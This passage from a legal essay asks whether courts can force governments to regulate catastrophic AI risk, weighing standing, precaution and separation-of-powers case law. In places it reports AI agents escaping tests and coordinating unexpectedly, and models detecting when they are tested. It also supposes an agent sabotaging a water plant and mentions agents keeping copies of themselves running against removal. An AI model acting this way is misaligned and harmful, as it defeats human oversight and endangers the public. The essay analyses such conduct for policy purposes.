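The association would therefore need the special rule that helped KlimaSeniorinnen. Several of the court's reasons for that rule also apply to AI. The harm might be irreversible, it would fall on people who cannot vote yet, and a lawsuit about it would be too complex for most individuals. But the judges said they were making the rule for the "specific context" of climate change. They drew on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives environmental groups access to courts, and no similar treaty exists for AI. In *Cannavacciuolo* the court declined to extend the rule even to associations complaining about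 toxic waste in Campania, so it probably would not extend it to AI.

A foreign association would also have to show that the state owed it a duty under the Convention. On the day it ruled against Switzerland, the court rejected *Duarte Agostinho v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), in which six young Portuguese had complained about emissions from most of Europe. It held that the other 32 states had no such duty to people in Portugal. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2017 Inter-American opinion under which a state can be responsible for harm that activities on its territory cause abroad. The Strasbourg court has not applied this reasoning to emissions, so residents of Paris could hardly use the Convention to make Britain regulate a company in London.

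If the judges let the association sue anyway, it would have to prove that AI is dangerous. In the Swiss case they accepted the dangers of climate change "as a matter of fact", relying on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that no government disputed. Britain would dispute the danger of AI, or at least its extent. The association could cite the International AI Safety Report, the incidents of 2026 and warnings from the government's own AI Security Institute. As in the German court, this evidence would help to prove that AI agents can escape from tests, but not that an escape might lead to extinction.

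**Causation** would be easier to prove than in an American court. Under the Strasbourg court's test, the association would only have to show that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", not that British regulation would prevent a catastrophe. A state also cannot excuse itself by pointing to other countries. If a London developer might build a dangerous model, compulsory testing could have a real prospect of stopping its release. The argument would be much weaker for a model that an American company trains in Texas and never sells in Britain.

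Even with standing and proof, the association would still have to show a breach, and the court would allow the government a wide margin of appreciation because governments have made no commitment on AI comparable to carbon neutrality. The Council of Europe adopted a convention on AI in May 2024, but it only requires each state to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses the state considers incompatible with human rights. The British government could say that it tests models through its institute, cooperates with developers and is still considering legislation. The judges might find no violation even if they thought this approach unwise.

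A judgment for the association would probably resemble the Swiss one and leave Britain to choose the remedy. The judges would be unlikely to prescribe a licensing system.

### Narrower claims with better prospects

The association could ask for much less. In *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway* (2025), the Strasbourg court considered licences to search for oil in the Barents Sea. It found no violation, but held that a state must assess a project's climate effects adequately and in good faith before it authorises extraction. *Tătar* had already required states to investigate industrial risks and share the results with the people exposed to them. Applied to AI, these cases would support a request for an independent assessment of the danger, which also looked like the most promising request in Germany. They would also require the government to publish the assessment. The British government could answer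 that its institute already does such work, so the dispute would be about what the institute had left out or kept secret. Standing would remain an obstacle in Strasbourg, but less so in a national court that lets associations sue more freely.

A person who had already suffered harm would have the strongest claim. The judges in the Swiss case said that their high threshold for future dangers does not apply to complaints about specific damage an applicant has already suffered. An AI agent might, for example, disable the controls of a water treatment plant, causing several deaths in the town. If the AI Security Institute had warned ministers two years earlier that agents could do this, and ministers had left developers and water companies unregulated, the relatives' case would look much like Öneryıldız's, because they would be identifiable victims of a danger the state knew about. They might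 obtain a judgment that Britain must regulate such agents, but only after people had died, which would be too late for a danger that might kill everyone the first time.

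## How the legal tests for uncertain harm apply to AI

A claimant who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has to go to court before it happens, when nobody can prove that it will. Courts have several tests for uncertain harm, and some require much more evidence than others. A claimant trying to make a government act generally has to show more than a government defending a rule it has already made. The evidence about AI in late 2026 would probably let a government defend fairly strict rules, but it would rarely be enough for a court to order a government to adopt them.

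### How likely the claimant's own injury has to be

Hunt's lawsuit against OpenAI failed because his injuries were not "certainly impending". The leading case on that requirement is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), decided by the U.S. Supreme Court. In 2008 Congress made it easier for the government to monitor the calls and emails of foreigners abroad. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued the same day because they talked to people the government probably wanted to monitor. The Court ruled against them five to four.

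Justice Samuel Alito listed what had to happen before the surveillance law could injure the claimants. The government had to target their contacts, use the new law instead of its other powers, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts, and pick up the claimants' own conversations. The claimants could only guess at each step, and Alito was especially unwilling to guess how independent people would use their judgement. Someone who fears a pandemic made with an AI model's help has the same difficulty, because the injury depends on an unidentified criminal choosing a model, getting past its safeguards and succeeding in a laboratory.

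The test is less strict than it sounds. Alito accepted in a footnote that a "substantial risk" had sometimes been enough, and in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) the Court treated such a risk as an alternative to certainty. Breyer (2013), in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, wrote for the four dissenters that certainty "is not, and never has been, the touchstone of standing". He inferred future interceptions from the government's motive, its technical capacity and its past behaviour, since it had already intercepted about 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one lawyer's client. A company that an AI agent had broken into could argue similarly, but a plaintiff who feared human extinction could not, because no past behaviour would support the inference.

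The claimants in *Clapper* also said that the threat of surveillance had forced them to spend money, such as on travel to talk to people in person. The U.S. Supreme Court held that people cannot "manufacture standing" by paying to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending. It also rejected the argument that the claimants should have standing because otherwise nobody could sue. The nonprofits in the San Francisco suit rely on spending of roughly the kind claimed in *Clapper*, so they had good reason to choose a state court.

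### Two to four cancers among half a million members

An injury can be very unlikely for each person and still almost certain for somebody in a large group. In the D.C. Circuit case *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the NRDC, an environmental organisation, challenged a rule that let companies keep producing methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The judges first dismissed the claim because they thought each member's yearly risk was trivial. They changed their minds five months later, after the EPA's expert explained that lifetime risk was a more sensible measure.

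The industry's expert put a person's lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 200,000, and the EPA's expert put it at 1 in 129,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members:

500,000 × 1/200,000 = 2.5

500,000 × 1/129,000 ≈ 3.9

The judges inferred that two to four members would develop cancer because of the rule, and that was enough for standing. If the members' risks are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them develops cancer is about 92%, even on the industry's figure:

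1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^500,000 ≈ 0.92

A large membership does not help in this way if the danger would kill everyone at once. Suppose the chance of human extinction from AI were also 1 in 200,000. The expected number of deaths among NRDC's members would still be 2.5, but that average would combine a tiny chance of half a million deaths with a near certainty of none. The chance that at least one member dies would be 1 in 200,000 regardless of how many members the organisation had.

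However, most published estimates of the danger from AI are much higher than 1 in 200,000. A 1% chance of extinction would expose every individual to 2,000 times the risk in the methyl bromide case. In that case, NRDC and the EPA both relied on a quantitative model, built by the EPA's expert, that linked the pesticide to cases of cancer. Nobody has a comparable model for AI, so a claimant would have difficulty justifying the estimate.

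It is also unclear how much of the methyl bromide ruling survives. The D.C. Circuit (2007) hesitated over a claim that a weak rule on tyre-pressure warnings endangered the 130,000 members of Public Citizen. It asked for more evidence, then dismissed the claim the following year. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to let the Sierra Club rely on the statistical likelihood that some of its 700,000 members would visit certain forests. Mank (2011) considers what *Summers* means for the methyl bromide case and says that his view has changed somewhat. The methyl bromide case does differ from *Summers*, because only some members visit a given forest but everyone lives under the ozone layer.

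NRDC still lost, because it had relied on consensus decisions by the parties to an ozone treaty, and the D.C. Circuit held that American courts could not enforce these as law. Promises that governments make at AI summits, which are not made under any treaty, would carry even less weight in those courts.

### Deference to regulators

Once a claimant is in court, judges must decide how closely to check the government's view of the science. That question arose in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), which concerned lead in petrol. Lead is poisonous in high doses, but people also take it in from food and old paint, so nobody could isolate the effect of exhaust fumes. The EPA still made refiners reduce the lead in stages over five years. The Clean Air Act let it regulate additives whose emissions "will endanger" health, and the manufacturers argued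 that this required proof of actual harm.

Five of the nine judges disagreed. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that danger combines probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can justify regulation, just as a large chance of a small one can. The EPA could draw conclusions from trends, incomplete data and theory, though not from "hunches or wild guesses". Congress endorsed this ruling in 1977 when it rewrote the provision later at issue in *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

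Wright relied on *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), in which a company was dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. The claim that swallowing the waste caused cancer rested only on an unproved medical theory. The court still held that the dumping endangered health, but gave the company a reasonable time to stop because the risk was somewhat remote.

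Wright concluded from that case that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Taken literally, this would justify almost any regulation meant to prevent extinction. If a 10% chance of 1,000 deaths (an expected loss of 100 lives) is just enough, then so is about a 1 in 80 million chance of eight billion deaths. Nobody can distinguish a chance that small from zero using evidence about AI, so the practical limit in such a case is Wright's rule against wild guesses.

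The U.S. Supreme Court deferred less to the regulator in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. The federal workplace safety agency had cut the limit on benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high concentrations, and the agency assumed that no level was safe. Five justices rejected the rule. Four of them held that the agency first had to show a "significant risk" at the existing limit, and three of those four added that the agency had to show that such a risk was more likely than not.

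Justice Stevens, who later wrote *Massachusetts v. EPA*, gave two examples to show how to judge whether a risk is significant. A one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly insignificant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour killed one person in a thousand, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant. He was interpreting one statute, and he did not require scientific certainty. But an agency that wanted to regulate AI under a similar law could not assume that every advanced model is dangerous.

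In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission thought the danger from buried nuclear waste was negligible, and had told its licensing boards to assume that the waste would release no radiation into the environment. It admitted that this was uncertain, but it had made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same calculation. The Supreme Court unanimously accepted the assumption. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". The Court repeated this in 2025, in a case about a railway in Utah.

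AI claimants often cite *Ethyl*, in which the court deferred to an agency's judgment that a risk was serious. But courts usually also defer when an agency judges a risk to be small, as the Court did in *Baltimore Gas*.

### Purely hypothetical risks in EU law

European judges apply a similar limit to precaution. In December 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, making related human medicines ineffective. The EU's own scientific committee did not think there was an immediate risk. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, challenged the ban in court.

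In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the General Court upheld the ban. It held that the EU could act before the harm became real, but not on the basis of a "purely hypothetical" risk that rested on conjecture. Available scientific data had to support the concern, and independent experts had to assess it first. Politicians could then depart from the experts' advice if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

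The Zurich woman who feared the particle collider failed a test much like this one, but she was trying to make a government act, whereas in *Pfizer* a government had to justify a step it had already taken.

### The tests compared

| Test | What someone has to show | Who has to show it | Effect of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US standing, *Clapper* | A certainly impending injury, or at least a substantial risk of one | The claimant | The judge dismisses the case |
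| US standing for a group, *NRDC v. EPA* | A measurable extra risk that will probably injure some members | The claimant | A small risk is enough if someone can calculate it |
| US agency that regulates, *Ethyl* and Benzene | A danger or a significant risk, depending on the statute | The agency | The court usually accepts a reasoned judgement |
| US agency that refuses, *Massachusetts v. EPA* | Reasons that fit the statute | The agency | Only profound uncertainty excuses it |
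| EU institution that regulates, *Pfizer* | A risk that scientific data support | The institution | It may act before the harm is certain |
| German duty to protect life, the collider case | A chain of events that others can check | The claimant | The government chooses between tenable views |
| German duty to protect nature, *Neubauer* | Sufficiently reliable signs of serious or irreversible harm | The claimant | Parliament must take the signs into account |
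| Dutch duty to protect, *Urgenda* | A genuine possibility of harm, then reasons for doing less than the agreed minimum | The claimant, then the government | It does not excuse inaction |
| Strasbourg, *Osman* | A real and immediate risk to an identified person | The applicant | The police need not act on a vague threat |
| Strasbourg, *KlimaSeniorinnen* | A serious and ascertainable threat, and inadequate rules | The applicant | The state must act but chooses the means |

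*Massachusetts v. EPA* and *Urgenda* were the only cases in which the government had to explain why it had not done more. The American government had to do so because of a statute, and the Dutch government because of its own climate commitments.

### Why permission to act does not create a duty

Most of the case law on precaution, including *Ethyl* and *Pfizer*, began when companies challenged a rule. A judge who upholds such a rule decides only that the government could reasonably treat the danger as serious, not that a government with a different view would have broken the law.

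Suppose a mayor may close a bridge whenever an engineer reports a possible crack. A court will uphold the closure even though the bridge might have stood for another century. The mayor could also lawfully keep the bridge open and ban lorries. Leaving it open would become unlawful at some point, perhaps when the bridge begins to sag, but that takes far more evidence than a possible crack.

German lawyers express this as two prohibitions. The state may not restrict people's freedom too much or protect them too little, and parliament is free to choose anything in between. Most of the evidence about AI catastrophe would justify a good deal of regulation without making any particular regulation compulsory.

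A legislature can narrow this gap with the word "shall", as in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Under the provision in *Ethyl*, the EPA only "may" regulate, but a court still helped to produce the lead rule. The EPA announced in early 1971 that it was considering limits on lead, and by October 1973 it still had not made a final decision on the health question. The D.C. Circuit gave it 30 days to decide, and the EPA issued its rule on 28 November. The order did not require the EPA to regulate, but the agency had already written two reports on the health effects of lead and proposed a rule twice. A deadline would be less likely to produce an AI rule if the regulator had not begun work or did not want to regulate.

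Some courts have faulted governments for doing too little, as in *Urgenda*, the Campania waste case and the Romanian gold mine case. None of these judgments required a government to regulate something when experts disagreed about whether it was dangerous at all.

### The evidence a claimant could file

Surveys would give a claimant the most striking numbers. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median rose from 5% to 10% when the question referred specifically to humans being unable to control AI. The more specific question should not have produced a higher estimate, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, and a government lawyer would certainly point this out.

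Other groups give lower figures. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while forecasters with a strong record on political and economic events put it at 0.38%. The participants exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is higher even though it covers only the next decade. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has dismissed the danger altogether.

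The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. As in Knight's account of uncertainty, there are no similar past events to count. There is also no tested theory like the one astronomers use to calculate the odds of an asteroid impact. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore consider the estimates little more than feelings expressed as numbers. They are probably right that a judge should not treat 5% as a measurement. But the range of estimates still shows that many informed people take the danger seriously, which is relevant where a legal test depends on whether scientists discuss it.

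The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a better document for a court because about a hundred experts from many countries contributed to it. A claimant could cite its finding that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a test may miss dangerous abilities. The government could cite its conclusion that the systems available when it was published, in February 2026, lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control. The claimant could reply that the report came out before the incidents of the summer.

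The developers' conduct may be more persuasive than their warnings, because they have spent money guarding against the danger. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later. Mondaq adds that heads of AI companies have accepted that development must slow down, and that Anthropic has called for limits on the pace of unchecked progress.

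How a claimant can use these statements depends on the defendant. In an American trial, a company's statements are generally admissible against that company, but in a suit against the government they may count as hearsay. If the suit challenges an agency's refusal to make a rule, the judges normally consider only the material the agency had before it, so the claimant should attach all the evidence to the original petition to the agency.

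The incidents of 2026 show that developers' controls can fail. According to Mondaq, OpenAI's agents also worked together in ways OpenAI had not expected, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents. But several other things would have to happen before an escape became a catastrophe.

Imagine two experts who agree that another agent will certainly escape. One thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an escaped agent becomes impossible to shut down, and a 1 in 100 chance that it then kills everyone. The other puts these chances at 1 in 5 and 1 in 2:

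1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

1 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10

They accept the same facts about the incidents, but their conclusions differ by a factor of 10,000. Evidence about the later steps might settle the disagreement, though more escapes would not. Such evidence could come from a test of whether an agent can keep copies of itself running while people try to remove them.

### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and extinction

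This evidence is strongest for attacks on computers by escaped agents. An American agency with power over AI could show a significant risk, and the European Commission could show that the risk is more than hypothetical. An agency that refused to act could hardly plead profound uncertainty. But a past victim would not automatically have standing to demand protection from future attacks. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could not get an order against chokeholds, because he had not shown that officers would probably choke him again. A single hospital that had been attacked might fail for the same reason, but a state with hundreds of hospitals would have a better chance because a future attack on at least one of them is more likely.

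Regulators could probably defend compulsory testing for biological weapons risks, because the potential harm is very great and developers' own precautions suggest that the concern has some basis. A private claimant in a US federal court would have difficulty under *Clapper* because the harm depends on what unknown criminals do. A German claimant might get further, but the government would still choose the safeguards.

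Even the more sceptical forecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction through a loss of control is about 1 in 260, well above the 1 in 1,000 that Stevens, in the Benzene case, thought a reasonable person might call significant. The estimate would not be enough by itself, because a forecast is only an opinion and the agency would need evidence that the risk was probably that high. The agency could combine the forecasts with the incidents and detailed published reasoning about how control might fail. Wright allowed "theoretical projections from imperfect data", and a court that followed him might accept that evidence in support of a testing requirement. A ban would be harder to defend, because the judges in both *Ethyl* and *Reserve Mining* noted that nobody had ordered an immediate stop.

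EU courts might or might not treat the loss-of-control argument as purely hypothetical. An assessment by an independent scientific panel would make a large difference, because the judges in *Pfizer* cared as much about how officials had reached their decision as about the result.

None of this would compel a government that disagreed. The government could cite the sceptics and the International AI Safety Report, and American judges would defer to the government much as they deferred to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Evidence tends to be weaker for larger alleged harms, so a lawyer who wants an order should probably sue over cyberattacks and ask for safeguards, such as secure test environments, that would also reduce the larger dangers.

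### Sunstein's principle and the risks of regulation

A claimant might reply that courts should treat extinction differently from other harms. Cass Sunstein generally objects to precaution because every option carries risks, so a rule against taking risks would forbid regulation as well as the thing regulated. But in *Laws of Fear* (2005) he makes an exception, which he calls the anti-catastrophe principle. If some outcomes are catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to them, a government should favour the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule economists call maximin. Sunstein wrote the principle for policymakers, and no court appears to have adopted it as a legal test.

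It is hard for a claimant to rely on both the principle and the surveys. If the claimant tells the judge that the chance of extinction is 5%, the judge has a probability, and Sunstein would weigh costs and benefits in the usual way. If the claimant says that the probability is unknowable, the surveys lose most of their value as evidence. Druzin and colleagues largely avoid this difficulty because their argument rests on the claim that nobody can rule out a catastrophe.

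Sunstein also accepts that a precaution makes no sense if it creates a catastrophic risk of its own. Regulation has caused new problems before. After the EPA began to restrict lead in gasoline, refiners needed another additive, and many chose methyl tertiary-butyl ether (MTBE), which also reduced smog. McGarity (2019) describes in *MTBE* how the additive had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater by the end of the 1990s. He identifies five occasions on which the EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced the damage, and he does not blame the lead rule.

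Congress had partly foreseen the problem of bad substitutes. Before the EPA could prohibit an additive, it had to find that the likely replacement would not be just as dangerous. An AI statute could similarly require a regulator to consider what developers and users would turn to instead before it restricted a type of model.

Restricting AI in one country could shift development to less careful developers elsewhere. Suppose a country can either leave frontier AI alone or freeze all training on its territory. If it does nothing, the worst outcome is that a domestic system escapes and kills everyone. If it freezes training, the worst outcome is that a reckless developer abroad takes the lead and its system does the same. A freeze might also delay a system that could have stopped an engineered pandemic. Maximin gives no reason to prefer either option, because their worst outcomes are the same.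 To break the tie, the government would need probabilities, but the principle is meant for cases where it has none.

This is a serious objection to a freeze in one country, but opponents of regulation often apply it too broadly. If a danger must be more than "purely hypothetical" to justify a rule, the same should be true of the dangers they attribute to the rule. A long freeze could plausibly help competitors abroad, and Mondaq reports that many people fear this. It is much less plausible that having to report serious incidents would make developers lose their lead. Having to protect their models from theft would probably extend that lead, since a careless competitor could no longer catch up by copying them.

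Testing before release is a closer case. A two-week test would give a competitor very little advantage, but a two-year test might give it the lead. An international freeze would answer most of the objection about competitors if inspectors could verify it, but it would still delay the medicines.

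## The separation-of-powers objection and the replies to it

The objection that regulation belongs to elected politicians ended *Juliana* and stopped both Indian petitions. The Dutch judges answered it by ordering only a result, and the German judges by enforcing a goal that parliament had already adopted. The courts disagreed partly because the objection combines four claims, and a good answer to one may not answer the others. Critics say that courts lack the authority, democratic legitimacy and competence to order regulation, and that they cannot enforce or supervise what they order.

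### Authority

*Baker v. Carr* (1962) is the leading US case on what courts may decide. Tennessee's constitution required the legislature to redraw its electoral districts every ten years, but the legislature had not done so since 1901. People had meanwhile moved to the cities, and 37% of voters could elect 20 of the 33 state senators. City voters sued, and the Supreme Court ruled six to two that federal courts could hear the case.

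Justice William Brennan listed six signs of a political question. The three that matter most here are that the Constitution's text gives the issue to another branch, that judges have no manageable standard for deciding it, and that they would first have to make a policy choice that isn't theirs to make. The other three concern respect for the other branches and the need for the country to take a single position.

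The US Constitution doesn't reserve civilian technology for any one branch, so the first sign is mostly absent for AI. The second and third are harder to avoid, because the Constitution contains no standard a judge could use to decide how much danger from AI is too much.

The best reply to the claim about authority is that courts enforce duties that others have imposed. An Irish statute of 2015 required the government to adopt a plan specifying how the country would move to a low-carbon economy by 2050. In *Friends of the Irish Environment v. Ireland* (2020), the Irish Supreme Court quashed the plan because it was too vague, reasoning that a policy becomes law once parliament has put it into an Act. The IIEA's *Taking Governments to Court* groups this judgment with *Urgenda* and *Neubauer* as part of a strong interventionist trend in Europe, but the Irish judges intervened much less than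 the Dutch judges in *Urgenda* because they only compared the plan with the Act.

*Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026) describes a similar ruling by a New York court in 2025. A 2019 state law gave the environment department until January 2024 to issue regulations that would cut emissions by 40% by 2030. The department missed the deadline and told the court that the regulations would impose "extraordinary and damaging costs" on residents. The court answered that cost was no legal excuse for ignoring a clear duty.

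This reply does not help a claimant who has no such duty to enforce, as is usually the case with AI. A legislature can also repeal a duty. New York's governor has lobbied publicly to soften the state's climate targets, and Irish politicians are discussing an amendment that would make climate challenges harder.

The reply is also weaker when the duty is very broad, as with the Dutch constitution's duty on the authorities to keep the country habitable or the European Convention's protection of life. Van der Schyff (2020), in *The Urgenda Case in the Netherlands on Climate Change*, finds gaps in the legal grounds of the *Urgenda* judgments, which relied heavily on international law, and thinks the courts should have paid more attention to the Dutch constitution. But the constitution's duty leaves judges to decide almost everything that matters, so critics could repeat the objection.

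### What constitutions say about missing laws

Some legal systems have already settled whether courts have this authority. Under section 6 of the United Kingdom's Human Rights Act 1998, a public authority breaks the law if it violates a Convention right, including by failing to act. But section 6(6) excludes failures to put a proposal for legislation before Parliament and failures to make primary legislation. The residents' association imagined earlier, which complains that no British law requires developers to test their models, would therefore lose in a UK court even if the judges accepted all its evidence.

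The association couldn't easily get a declaration of incompatibility either, because a judge can only make one about an existing provision. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court declared the Civil Partnership Act incompatible with the Convention because it excluded couples of different sexes, and Parliament changed the law the following year. The UK has no Act on frontier AI that a court could declare incompatible in the same way. Section 6(6) does not bind the court in Strasbourg, so the association could still complain there after losing in the UK courts.

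South Africa's constitution, by contrast, requires the state to "respect, protect, promote and fulfil" the rights it lists, and expressly lets the Constitutional Court decide that Parliament has failed to meet a constitutional obligation.

*Minister of Health v. Treatment Action Campaign* (2002) concerned nevirapine, a drug that reduces the chance of a mother passing HIV to her baby at birth. The manufacturer had offered it free for five years, but the government limited it to two test sites in each of the nine provinces while it studied the drug's safety and the risk of resistance. The Constitutional Court unanimously ordered the government to lift the restriction and carry out a comprehensive programme against mother-to-child transmission, within its available resources. The judges admitted intruding on the executive but called it "an intrusion mandated by the Constitution itself".

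The government had pleaded uncertainty, but the judges knew which measure would work and that it cost little. South Africa's drug regulator had already approved nevirapine, and the World Health Organization recommended it. The case is therefore less promising for AI than the government's plea makes it look.

*Glenister v. President of the Republic of South Africa* (2011) came closer to an order to legislate. Parliament had abolished an independent unit that investigated corruption and created a weaker one inside the police. By five votes to four, the Constitutional Court held that the state's duty to protect rights required an adequately independent unit, and gave Parliament 18 months to correct the law. The majority took much of its standard for independence from anti-corruption treaties that South Africa had joined. Parliament amended the law in 2012, but in 2014 the court found the amendment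 inadequate and deleted the offending words itself.

A South African claimant could use *Glenister* to argue that the duty to protect life requires an independent AI regulator. The court would have the authority to agree, but no treaty describes what such a regulator must be able to do.

Portugal's constitution has a procedure for cases where parliament fails to pass a law the constitution needs. The Constitutional Court can find that this failure violates the constitution, but it then only notifies parliament. Private citizens cannot start the procedure themselves.

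### Democratic legitimacy

Even where a constitution gives judges the power, critics can argue that it should not have. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the best-known version of this argument in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). Waldron argues that people disagree in good faith about what rights require. When a legislature settles the disagreement, every citizen has had an equal say in choosing those who vote. Courts also decide by voting, but only the judges' votes count.

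Waldron's argument is narrower than his admirers sometimes suggest. He argued against courts overriding legislation and excluded review of the executive, so his argument has little force against a judge who asks an agency to justify its refusal to act. He also assumed a legislature in reasonably good working order.

Tennessee's legislature was not working properly in 1962. Voters could not correct the unfair districts at an election because those districts determined who won. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely drew on such cases to argue that judges should mostly leave policy alone, but should intervene when those in power block political change or when a majority systematically disadvantages a minority. Others have extended his theory to future generations, who cannot vote. The Korean judges reasoned similarly when they objected to shifting the burden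 of emissions cuts onto people who were too young to vote or not yet born.

This extension suits climate change better than AI. Much of the damage from today's emissions will fall on people who are not alive yet. If Hubinger is right that AI might kill everyone within a decade, most of the victims would be today's voters, who can vote to protect themselves. Children and foreigners cannot, but governments routinely make decisions that affect both groups.

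Future people would want to exist, and they would probably also want the medicines that AI might discover. No one knows how they would weigh one against the other. A judge who speaks for them has to guess, and there is no reason to think that judges guess better than legislators.

A legislature's inaction is also ambiguous. Parliament may have debated and rejected a licensing scheme for AI, or it may never have considered the subject. A court that ordered such a scheme would overrule a vote only in the first case. Judges could reasonably treat the two cases differently, although a government can always claim that it considered a law and decided against it.

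### Competence

The legal theorist Lon Fuller argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that courts are bad at "polycentric" problems, in which every part depends on every other. In his example, a woman leaves her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". Whether one museum should get the Renoir depends on who gets the Cézanne and all the other paintings. Fuller compared such a problem to a spider web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others. Trials are poorly suited to these problems because the two parties can't isolate one question to argue about.

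In 2021, for example, India's Supreme Court restricted overhead power lines across a vast area to protect the great Indian bustard, an endangered bird that flies into them. It also gave companies a year to put many existing lines underground. According to *From Litigation to Implementation* (Lozada Gomez and Çalı, 2025), the area contained a large part of the country's solar and wind potential. The government complained that the order was slowing the move away from fossil fuels, and the court changed it in 2024.

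Lando (2022), in *Should Courts Decide Climate Policies?*, criticizes *Urgenda* in the same way. Judges in a civil trial consider only the evidence the parties bring, and the Dutch government could hardly attack a climate goal it officially supported. The judges therefore never heard from economists such as William Nordhaus, whose central estimate of the best policy allowed 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. These economists disagree mainly about the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss should count than a present one. A loss of $1 million a century from now counts as about $52,000 today at a rate of 3% a year, and about $370,000 at 1%. Lando doubts that judges can choose between such rates.

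But the Dutch judges asked whether the government had done the minimum its own commitments required, not which policy was best, and governments had already chosen a 2 °C limit instead of Nordhaus's optimum. Lando also acknowledges that he does not compare courts with parliaments. Elected governments do not always weigh costs and benefits carefully either. According to Setzer and Higham, since January 2026 the EPA has assigned no monetary value to the lives that its vehicle emissions rules save.

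Lando's example of precaution is a more serious problem for AI. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and removes a one in a million risk of a disaster that would kill a million people. It saves one life on average, and $1 billion is far more than governments normally spend to save a life. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, the cost per expected life saved falls to $125,000, which is cheap. If the risk of that disaster is one in a billion instead, the cost rises to $125 million. A judge deciding whether the measure was worth taking would need to know the probability of the disaster, which nobody knows.

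The best reply to the claim about competence is that a judge can check whether a government has reasons for its policy without deciding which policy is right. That was the method in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, and it doesn't require the judge to have an opinion on discount rates. Fuller himself accepted that almost every dispute is polycentric to some degree. Courts can also get help, as in Brazil, where the Supreme Court has a unit that supports its judges in complex cases and develops indicators for monitoring what happens after a ruling. But experts can advise a judge only on facts, not on how much risk a society should accept for a cure for cancer.

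### Remedies that hand the decision back

Several scholars think critics exaggerate the conflict, because a court can find a violation without making the final decision. Mark Tushnet argues in *Weak Courts, Strong Rights* (2008) that judges can reasonably enforce even expensive social rights if the legislature can respond to their rulings through ordinary legislation. Rosalind Dixon's *Responsive Judicial Review* (2023) explains when judges should step in. Legislatures sometimes fail to act because they overlook a problem or are too busy, even though most voters would support action. A court order can put the subject on the agenda. If politicians persistently do nothing, Dixon thinks judges may need to be firmer.

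In *Destabilization Rights* (2004), Charles Sabel and William Simon found that judges in American lawsuits over schools, prisons and police forces had moved away from issuing detailed commands. In the newer cases, the judge finds that an institution is failing and protected from political pressure, then makes the parties negotiate a provisional plan with goals that others can measure. The parties publish the results and revise the plan as they learn.

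These remedies largely answer the claims about legitimacy and competence. For AI, a court could require a government to choose a safety standard, publish how developers perform against it and review it every year. If the standard proved foolish, the government could change it without returning to court.

However, a weak remedy works only if the politicians respond. A government that has considered the danger and decided not to regulate can simply repeat its decision, and Dixon's argument from inertia does not apply to it. Sabel and Simon's method depends on learning from failure. A prison can try a plan, count the assaults, and revise the plan if there are too many. A government can learn this way from cyberattacks by AI agents, but not from a disaster that leaves nobody to revise the plan.

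A strong court order creates its own inertia, because people who want to change the rule it sets have to overcome delay. Lozada Gomez and Çalı apply Dixon's term "reverse burdens of inertia" to the three years it took to correct the order on power lines.

### What governments did after losing

Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". They depend on the government to carry out their orders, even orders against the government itself.

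Climate cases now provide some evidence of how often governments comply with court orders. Setzer and Higham count at least 163 cases filed between 2015 and 2025 against a government's climate policy as a whole. The Dutch government met its target narrowly and with luck, the German parliament acted within months, and the Korean parliament was six months late. Results elsewhere have been more mixed. In the table below, the New York case comes from Setzer and Higham and the others from Lozada Gomez and Çalı.

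| Case | What the court ordered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| *Leghari v. Pakistan* (2015) | Carry out the existing climate policy, with a new commission to oversee it | The commission reported 66% of priority measures complete by 2017, but the claimant doubts the effect |
| *Shrestha v. Nepal* (2018) | Pass a climate law | Parliament passed environment and forest laws in 2019, but no climate law |
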